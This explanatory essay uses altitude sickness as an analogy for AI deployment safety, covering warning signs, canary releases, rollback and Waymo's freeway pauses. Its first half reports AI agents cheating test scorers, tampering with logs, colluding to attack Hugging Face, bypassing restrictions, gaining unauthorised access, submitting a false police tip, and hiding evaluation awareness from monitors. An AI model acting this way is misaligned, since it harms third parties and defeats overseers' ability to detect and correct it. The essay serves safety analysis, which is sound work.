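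### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), mostly covers the week from 7 to 13 July.

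OpenAI had placed each agent in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. But noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The apparent motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The first sign was ordinary cheating. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout the test. The agents then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats and tried to tamper with logs.

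Of the three cases, this one most resembles altitude sickness in which a headache is followed by grave illness. Stopping the test at the first cheat would have prevented most of that week's activity. But an early sign helps only if someone is watching for it. The records were also less reliable than a doctor's notes, because 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified.

In response, OpenAI promised improvements to its training, supervision, infrastructure and incident response. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls these steps good but prosaic, and complains that OpenAI reflects little on its decisions or safety culture in its own account.

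### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder behaviour. During tests and the company's own use, Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and got around restrictions on data and one of its tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

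In most of the cases, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), adds that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures. That is only partly reassuring, since users give agents unclear instructions every day.

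In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, and the incident took about two months to come to light. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effect. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it confirmed its safeguards were adequate.

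Before these milder cases became public, Anthropic had already disclosed four more serious incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It disclosed three on 30 July and the fourth on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and the company found it only in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan, and found no other incidents as serious.

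A headache is useful to a climber because it comes before serious altitude sickness and the climber notices it at once. If a company finds the mild cases of a problem only when it searches after a serious one, they can't serve as a warning, even if they happened first.

### Do mild signs predict serious ones?

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, a news report by Cawley (2026), states the usual assumption in its title. The best support for this assumption comes from research on training. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes a 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. Another Anthropic study, from August 2026, also found that models which learned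 to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

This is good evidence that learning to cheat can cause worse behaviour. It doesn't show what proportion of cheating models will cause serious harm in use, which a company needs to know before it halts a release.

AI agents are more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's successful cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Some agents saw a teammate's cheat that had passed the checks, while others saw an empty record. On a new problem, 70% of the first group cheated, compared with 32% of the second. These were all cases of cheating on tasks, so the experiments show only that one mild warning sign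 predicts more mild ones.

A table like the one for trekkers would need some models that don't cheat, and there are hardly any. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports finding cheating in all of its capability tests in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI treats its rates as minimums because its monitor misses some cases. In the audit by Kouremetis, 21 of the 22 models cheated.

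Suppose that two of those 22 models later caused a serious incident, and that both were among the 21 that had cheated. The predictive value of cheating would be 2 ÷ 21, or 9.5%. A model picked at random from all 22 would have a 2 ÷ 22, or 9.1%, chance of being one of the two, so whether a model has ever cheated is almost useless as a warning.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers. To be useful for prediction, these logs would also have to include mild signs that led to nothing worse, comparable to the 392 trekkers who had AMS and recovered. Companies have little reason to collect those cases unless somebody requires it.

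### Cheating in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs

If nearly every model cheats sometimes, a trigger could depend on how often a model cheats. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test runs 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeats each version of a scenario five times. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan and InternetUA.

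| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A rule to halt at the first cheat would stop all of these models. At a rate of 0.8%, even GPT-6.2 Astra has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs, and it would almost certainly do so in 1,000.

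A regulator could instead set a maximum cheating rate. A limit of 5% would allow the first four models in the table and stop the other four. But nobody has shown that a model at 8% is more likely to cause a serious incident than one at 4%, so the limit would be even more arbitrary than the climbers' 500 metres. Even a low rate can mean a lot of cheating if an agent does enough tasks. If the test were typical of ordinary work, an agent that cheated in 0.8% of runs and did a million tasks a day would cheat 8,000 times a day.

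The rates are more useful for comparing a model with its predecessor. If a company's model cheats in 4% of runs and its successor cheats in 12% of runs on the same scenarios, something has probably gone wrong in training. This is similar to watching whether a climber's headache gets worse, and it doesn't require knowing which rate is dangerous.

The kind of misbehaviour could also matter more than the amount. A climber with a headache stays at the same altitude, while one who is walking unsteadily goes down. A company could likewise pause the release and investigate if a model cheats in ordinary ways, but withdraw the model if it tampers with logs or deceives the people checking it. Nobody has measured how well those rarer signs predict disaster either, but there are far fewer of them to investigate.

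*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitors found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. In a million responses, that is fewer than 100 cases of the first kind and fewer than two of the second. Nobody is going to read 8,000 transcripts a day, but a person could easily read two.

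### Showing it to a few users first

Companies can also use a canary release, in which they give a new version to a small share of users and watch for problems in real use before giving it to everyone else. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners took underground, because gas would overcome the birds before it harmed the miners.

How much use a canary release needs depends on how rare the harm is. If a harm occurs in a fraction r of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is:

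Chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately:

n = 3 / r

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. It therefore takes about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs once in 100,000 sessions. After 100,000 sessions, the chance is only 63%.

The next table applies this to a service with 10 million sessions a day that gives the new version to 1% of its users, or 100,000 sessions a day.

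| How often the harm occurs | Sessions for a 95% chance of one case | Time with 1% of users | Cases per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 43 minutes | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 hours | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 days | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 days | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 days | 1 |

A large service can find fairly common faults within a day, but it will almost certainly miss a harm that occurs once in 10 million sessions. A company with a tenth as many users would need ten times as long for each row of the table.

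The calculation assumes that somebody recognises the harm every time. If users report only one case in ten, the company needs 3 million sessions instead of 300,000 to learn of a harm that occurs once in 100,000. Detecting a harm is harder still if the old version caused some of the same complaints. If complaints rise from 1.0% of sessions to 1.1%, the company would need about 163,000 sessions on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a standard statistical test.

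Observing more sessions doesn't help if the company is measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update was in effect a canary release, and the users liked the model. Ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in its mistaken conclusion that the update was ready for release.

Some harms also appear only at scale. One per cent of the 1,200 agents that used the message board would be 12, and 12 agents might never have organised an attack. Agents may be more likely to misbehave when others around them do. In Vaid's experiments with networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A canary release in which each agent worked alone could therefore make a model look honest even if it would cheat much more in a group.

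A canary release can detect a harm only after it has happened. That is acceptable for a wrong refund but not for a harm so serious that it must not happen even once.

### How long a hold must last

Harms also take time to discover. This detection lag was about three days for the GPT-4o update, counting from the start of the release. It was about two months for the false tip to the police and about seven months for Anthropic's January incident. Most climbers, by contrast, know by the next morning whether they have acute mountain sickness.

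A company that wants to learn of a harm before it expands a release has to wait for the harm to occur and then for someone to find it. With r as the frequency of the harm, m as the number of sessions a day in the trial and D as the detection lag in days, the hold should last about:

Hold = 3 / (r × m) + D

If a harm occurs once in 100,000 sessions and the trial runs 100,000 sessions a day, the first part of the hold is three days. A three-day lag makes the hold six days, a 60-day lag makes it 63, and a seven-month lag makes it about 213. When the lag is long, it makes up most of the hold, so adding users to the trial hardly shortens it.

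This estimate is cautious because it assumes that every case takes the same time to surface. If the lag instead follows an exponential distribution with an average of 60 days, a few cases will surface early, and a hold of about 20 days would give a 95% chance of learning of at least one. Under either assumption, the 14 days that Anthropic now waits before using a new model in research would often be too short to reveal a harm like the false tip.

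During a long hold, a small trial at least limits the damage, in this example to about 63 cases over 63 days instead of about 6,300.

Unlike a climber, a company can also shorten the lag. After its incidents, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that checks its models' actions during tests in real time. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, if a model tries aggressively to probe or escape the test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This cuts the lag from months to almost nothing for the behaviour it can detect. A company that invests in such monitoring has a fair argument for shorter holds, but only against the harms its monitors can detect.

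### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, whereas a climber's headache doesn't go away because a doctor asks about it. The newest models suspect a test most of the time. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of runs it considered whether it was in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning.

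Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it considers that it might be in a test, and it considers this in 960 of a company's 1,000 test runs. Only the other 40 runs would show how it behaves the rest of the time. If all 1,000 runs were informative and showed no misbehaviour, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour was below 0.3%. With only 40 informative runs and no misbehaviour, the same confidence would apply only to a rate below about 7%.

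That is the worst case. A model can consider that it may be in a test and carry on as before. The 96% makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it used to be, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved any differently. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI models, warns that more capable models will probably also be better at hiding their awareness of tests.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it mentioned this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone relying only on what the models wrote would have concluded that awareness was falling.

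Training can likewise hide cheating without removing its cause, and instructions can change the form cheating takes. Kouremetis told models not to cheat, in increasingly strict terms, and the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers online towards probing the test's infrastructure.

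It can be hard to tell why a new model behaves better than the last. In a July test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

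### Signs that are harder to fake

One reply is that bad behaviour in a test is still evidence, even if good behaviour proves little. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. Anthropic reports a similar result. It edited a transcript from one of its own incidents to make it clearer that the setting was real, and Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but went ahead anyway.

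A failed test is a reasonable trigger for a halt, but a pass is a weak reason to speed up. Climbers already treat symptoms this way, since even those who feel well are still expected to stay within the cap on ascent.

Another reply is to monitor models in real use, where there is less reason to suspect a test. This works only while monitors can follow what a model is doing, which AISI calls monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

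OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working for a monitor to read. The previous best was about six minutes. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less of their reasoning when told they are being monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

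A third option is to read the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between receiving a request and answering it. This is the nearest thing AI has to an oximeter, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic does it. An investigator examines each transcript from an automated audit, using tools that translate internal activity into readable form. A judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model's awareness of a test is connected to a concrete choice it made.

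Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure is more worrying than AISI's 96%, because it counts only cases in which awareness seems to have affected what the model did.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. That awareness might have made the model more cautious, or more willing to misbehave because it thought nobody could get hurt. Anthropic could find out more by weakening the internal signs of awareness and running the same audit again. If misbehaviour rose, the company would know that its ordinary tests had been too reassuring, and by roughly how much.

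Internal readings, like an oximeter's, are useful only if someone knows which readings come before trouble. They could also stop working if a company trained its models until the readings looked good, because a model might learn to produce normal readings while still misbehaving. A company can reduce that risk by keeping some monitors out of training and using them only to check the finished model.

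## Descent and rollback

The last part of the climber's rule is to go down when symptoms get worse. An AI company can also reverse a step, often within a day, by restoring an earlier model or restricting what the current one may do. But descending to lower altitude treats the climber who is ill, because the air there is thicker. A faulty AI system mostly harms other people and other computers, and withdrawing it does not undo that harm.

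### Why going down works

Descent treats altitude illness by removing its cause, a shortage of oxygen. If oxygen pressure changes by about 6% for every 500 metres, going down 300 metres raises it by roughly 4%, and going down 1,000 metres by roughly 13%. *Altitude hypoxia and hypoxemia* calls descent the single best treatment for AMS and HACE, and says that symptoms typically clear after a drop of 300 to 1,000 metres. One likely reason such small changes help so much is that the climber often felt well at the lower height a night or two before, so the body has already begun to adjust to the air there.

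For HACE and HAPE, Wedmore and colleagues advise descending as far and as fast as possible until the symptoms have gone. *An update on environment-induced pulmonary edema* reports that the symptoms of HAPE disappear within hours of a rapid descent to low altitude, apart from a reduced capacity for exercise. The fluid visible on lung scans clears completely within three to five days.

Some patients can recover without going down. Hackett and Shlim write that people with mild HAPE who reach a clinic with enough oxygen may be able to rest there for two to four days. Oxygen works for the same reason as descent, and both are much more effective against HAPE than drugs.

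### When a climber can't go down

Bad weather, steep ground or an injury can make descent impossible, and the illness can make it harder. People with HAPE should exert themselves as little as possible, so Wedmore and colleagues prefer to move them by vehicle. If they have to walk, someone else should carry their load. *High altitude pulmonary edema (HAPE) in a Himalayan trekker* describes a patient who kept ascending with symptoms and then needed an airlift from 4,410 metres to 1,300 metres.

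Bottled oxygen is one of two stopgaps that can keep a patient alive until descent is possible. At one or two litres a minute, it eases the headache of AMS within about half an hour and the other symptoms over several hours. The small cans that shops sell to tourists hold five litres at most, enough for a few minutes.

The other is a portable pressure chamber, an airtight bag that holds one person. A helper inflates it with a foot pump, and the higher pressure inside mimics a descent of about 1,500 to 1,800 metres. The bag and pump together weigh around 6.5 kilograms. Sessions usually last one or two hours, and someone has to pump 10 to 20 times a minute throughout to clear the carbon dioxide the patient breathes out.

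In trials that *Altitude hypoxia and hypoxemia* summarises, an hour in a chamber briefly relieved AMS but had no lasting benefit. Omidi and colleagues report that the Wilderness Medical Society grades the evidence for the chamber as moderate, compared with high for descent and oxygen. Wedmore and colleagues call the evidence for the chamber strong in one passage and only anecdotal in another, but they consistently say its purpose is to stabilise patients until they can descend.

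### What a company can withdraw

An AI company can withdraw a version of a model, some of its permissions, its access to certain users or places, or the resources for further training.

| What the company withdraws | Example | How quickly | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model version | OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o in 2025 | About a day | Advice the model had already given |
| Permissions | Anthropic's removal of live internet access from its internal tests in 2026 | As soon as someone changes the settings | Forms already submitted on real websites |
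| Users or places | Waymo's restriction of freeway driving in May 2026 | The day after the incidents | The same software, still driving in cities |
| Further training | OpenAI's delay to its most powerful models in September 2026 | At once, if training has not begun | Every model already in use |

A company can return to an earlier version of a model only if it has kept that version and has enough computers to run it. OpenAI's overnight change to GPT-4o's system prompt was a stopgap, like giving oxygen to a climber with altitude sickness before the descent. It limited the harm while the company prepared the rollback.

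Removing a permission is faster and more precise, but it can itself do damage if an agent is in the middle of a task. An agent that loses access while moving money between two accounts may have taken it out of the first without paying it into the second. Companies can reduce this danger by designing tasks so that an interrupted one either finishes or is fully undone.

Halting further training is more like staying in camp than descending. It prevents the next increase in capability, but the models people already use remain as capable as before.

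The speed of a rollback often matters less than the time it takes to notice the problem, because the harm continues through both. If noticing the problem takes 60 days and the rollback takes one day, the harm lasts 61 days. Halving the rollback time would shorten the harm by half a day, or less than 1%.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, is the fullest example of a company widening a system's autonomy in stages and then narrowing it. Its cars were already carrying passengers on city streets when it began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. By the following autumn it also offered them in Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

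Waymo twice restricted its cars' freeway driving after some of them drove into road works, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. A company committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active road works. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes.

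FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that this pause covered several US markets and that the cars kept running on ordinary streets. Waymo found that the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding another hazard. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June, 37 days after the committee's decision. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, but none had to go to a garage, because Waymo owns them all and the remedy was mainly software.

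The problem came back, with eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). In another incident that month, a car drove briefly onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were holding back traffic.

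On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department justified the order by saying that neither an earlier restriction nor the fixes Waymo made after 18 May had ended the pattern of incidents. Despite that headline, the order covered only California, and Waymo voluntarily extended the pause to its other freeway markets.

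On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent remedy for that problem, so it is keeping driverless cars off freeways for now. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already finished the software update for that fault on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It did not have to withdraw any service to fix it, much as a clinic can treat mild HAPE without sending the patient to a lower altitude.

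Waymo had narrowed its service in a similar way that spring, when its cars had trouble with flooded roads. NHTSA records that the company tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

Restricting where the service operated worked well as an emergency measure. It kept driverless cars off freeways, and so out of freeway construction zones, while Waymo's city service continued. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can keep learning about those roads. Climbers gradually lose their acclimatisation after they descend, but Waymo can use the time to prepare to return to driverless service there.

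The weak point was the return to service, as the freeway problem recurred within about 14 weeks of the June reopening. NHTSA is also investigating whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, and most of those violations came after the update. Descending helps a climber recover but doesn't show that the same ascent will be safe next time. Similarly, withdrawing a system doesn't show that a repair has worked.

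### Does a good crash record change the decision?

Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, and 95% fewer serious ones. Fortune reports that the 82% figure is based on more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

This is a strong argument for leaving the city service open. It could also be an argument against the freeway ban, because some passengers will drive themselves or hire a human driver instead. If the 82% reduction applied equally to freeways, each of those trips would have more than five times the injury-crash risk of a driverless one.

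But an average over all roads can hide a problem on one kind of road. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so they do not affect its crash figures. The department was concerned that a car could drive at speed into a group of road workers, an event that would be rare but could be very bad. Those workers also get no benefit from the ride. With the city service still running, a ban limited to freeways seems a reasonable trade-off for reducing that danger.

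### A rule or a judgement?

Neither freeway pause seems to have followed a trigger that Waymo set in advance. According to Waymo's chronology, a committee met after each group of incidents and decided what to do. Seven incidents on one day in May led to a pause, but after eight incidents over about five weeks in the autumn, Waymo updated its software and kept driverless cars on the freeways until California intervened. A rule based on the number of incidents per day could explain the difference, but Waymo mentions no such rule.

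California applied at most a general standard. Deciding that a hazard is imminent takes judgement, and the department made that judgement after several months of incidents.

Under a rule like the climbers', if one driverless car entered a closed lane, freeway service in that area would stop until the company found the cause. A first incident on 1 October would have stopped local freeway service 41 days before the order. The rule would also have stopped service after some harmless mistakes, perhaps including a car clipping the edge of a badly marked closure. These extra suspensions seem acceptable while the cars can still use other streets.

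The conditions for reopening are just as vague. The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but Potter reports no deadline for its review. A regulator could define "reliably" with the formula for rare harms, n = 3 / r. To be 95% confident that cars enter closed lanes less than once per million freeway miles, it would need about three million miles of testing with no such entries. Those miles would have to include a realistic number of road works.

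### What a rollback can't bring back

Waymo owns every car that runs its software, and the hazard was confined to certain roads. AI developers often have neither advantage.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer descend by rolling the model back. It can delete its own copy and release a corrected version, but anyone who has downloaded the old one can keep using it. If someone discovers a serious fault two months after release, the harm on a hosted service lasts for those two months plus the day or so it takes to roll back. If the weights are public and people keep using the model for two years, the fault can do harm for about 12 times as long.

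This is a good reason to host a model for a while before publishing it, and to require stronger evidence of safety for publication than for a hosted release. Even then, the developer has to keep the weights secure during the trial, which Stability AI failed to do with Stable Diffusion.

Theft of a model has the same effect as publication, except that the company may not know it has happened. A rollback may even make things worse. If the stolen model is good at finding weaknesses in software, withdrawing it from everybody takes it away from the people defending the software but not from the thieves. Leaving it open to everyone would help other attackers too, so the better response is probably to restrict it to trusted defenders.

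A rollback prevents an agent from taking more harmful actions, but it doesn't repair the harm already done, and some harm is easier to repair than others. A backup could restore the 9,100-megabyte file that the agent deleted from another team. A company can refund a mistaken payment, though the customer may have missed a bill in the meantime. But nobody can make a secret private again after an agent has posted it, and a company whose computers were attacked may still be checking for hidden damage long after the agent has lost its access. Companies can prepare by keeping backups and detailed logs, and by making agents wait for approval before they do anything irreversible.

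Altitude illness also becomes irreversible at death, but until then descent can still help gravely ill patients, because the damage in their lungs or brain can heal once they have enough oxygen. Rolling back an AI system does not repair existing damage in the same way.

Methods are even harder to withdraw than weights. If OpenAI had withdrawn o1, its rivals would still have known that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length. Publishing a result can save competitors months of failed experiments, even if the paper leaves out the details. A company can limit what rivals learn only by deciding, before it announces a model, what to disclose.

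### Users who depend on the model

People organise their work around a model, and some become attached to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users objected that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. The removal was an ordinary product change, but a safety rollback could meet the same resistance. Reversing the flattering GPT-4o update had been easier, probably in part because it had been out for only a few days.

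Rolling back a model becomes more disruptive as businesses come to depend on it, which raises the threshold for acting on a warning. If a warning has a one-in-ten chance of being right, acting on it is worthwhile only if the loss prevented would be more than nine times the loss caused by a false alarm. Suppose each business using a model would lose one day of work if it were withdrawn in its first week, and five days if it were withdrawn a year later. The loss prevented would then have to exceed 45 days of work per business after a year, compared with nine in the first week. The company therefore has a stronger reason to ignore the warning after a year, even though the model is no safer.

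In some settings, withdrawing an AI system could itself hurt people. If a hospital has replaced its night-time staff with an AI system that sorts urgent cases, it cannot safely switch the system off during the night unless it has people who can still do the work or an older system that still runs.

A company can make rollback easier by running the old version alongside the new one for several months, as an expedition leaves its lower camp standing. It can also rehearse the switch back, so that customers find out before an emergency what would break. Both measures cost money, and the old version may have faults of its own, but rollback is much harder if the company shuts down the old model on the day it launches the new one.

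Downloadable weights have an advantage here, because users can keep a published model for as long as they like. This protects people who depend on a harmless model, but it also makes a dangerous one impossible to withdraw.

### A mountain that keeps rising

If a mountain rose by 100 metres a day, a climber who stopped at 4,000 metres with a headache would keep slowly gaining altitude while in camp. If they went down 500 metres, the mountain would carry them back to 4,000 in five days. To stay at one altitude, they would have to walk down 100 metres every day.

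An AI company is in a similar position if other developers keep releasing downloadable models a few months behind the leaders. Suppose the gap is six months, and a company withdraws a model because it is too useful for cyberattacks. About six months later, a downloadable model will be able to do much the same, and nobody can withdraw that one. The rollback therefore delays this danger by six months.

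The comparison applies to dangers that come from a capability being available at all, not to faults in one company's product. Another developer's progress doesn't put Waymo's cars back on the freeway or make ChatGPT flatter its users, so a company that rolls back a faulty product can keep the rollback in place for as long as it likes.

Leading developers also help raise the mountain, because others copy their models and methods. If copying accounted for a third of the other developers' progress and stopped entirely when the leader withdrew its model, they would advance at two-thirds of their former speed and take nine months to close the gap instead of six. In practice the withdrawal would gain less than those three months, because the others could keep using outputs and methods they already had.

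A rise of 100 metres a day is well within the climbers' cap, so a climber whose headache has cleared could acclimatise to it for some time, although not above the altitude where acclimatisation fails. Going down is therefore useful mainly because it gives the climber a few days to get well enough to cope with the height when it returns. Similarly, the company in the example would spend its six months finding and repairing the weaknesses that the model could exploit. The company might need to keep the model running for the people doing the repairs, even after withdrawing it from everyone else.
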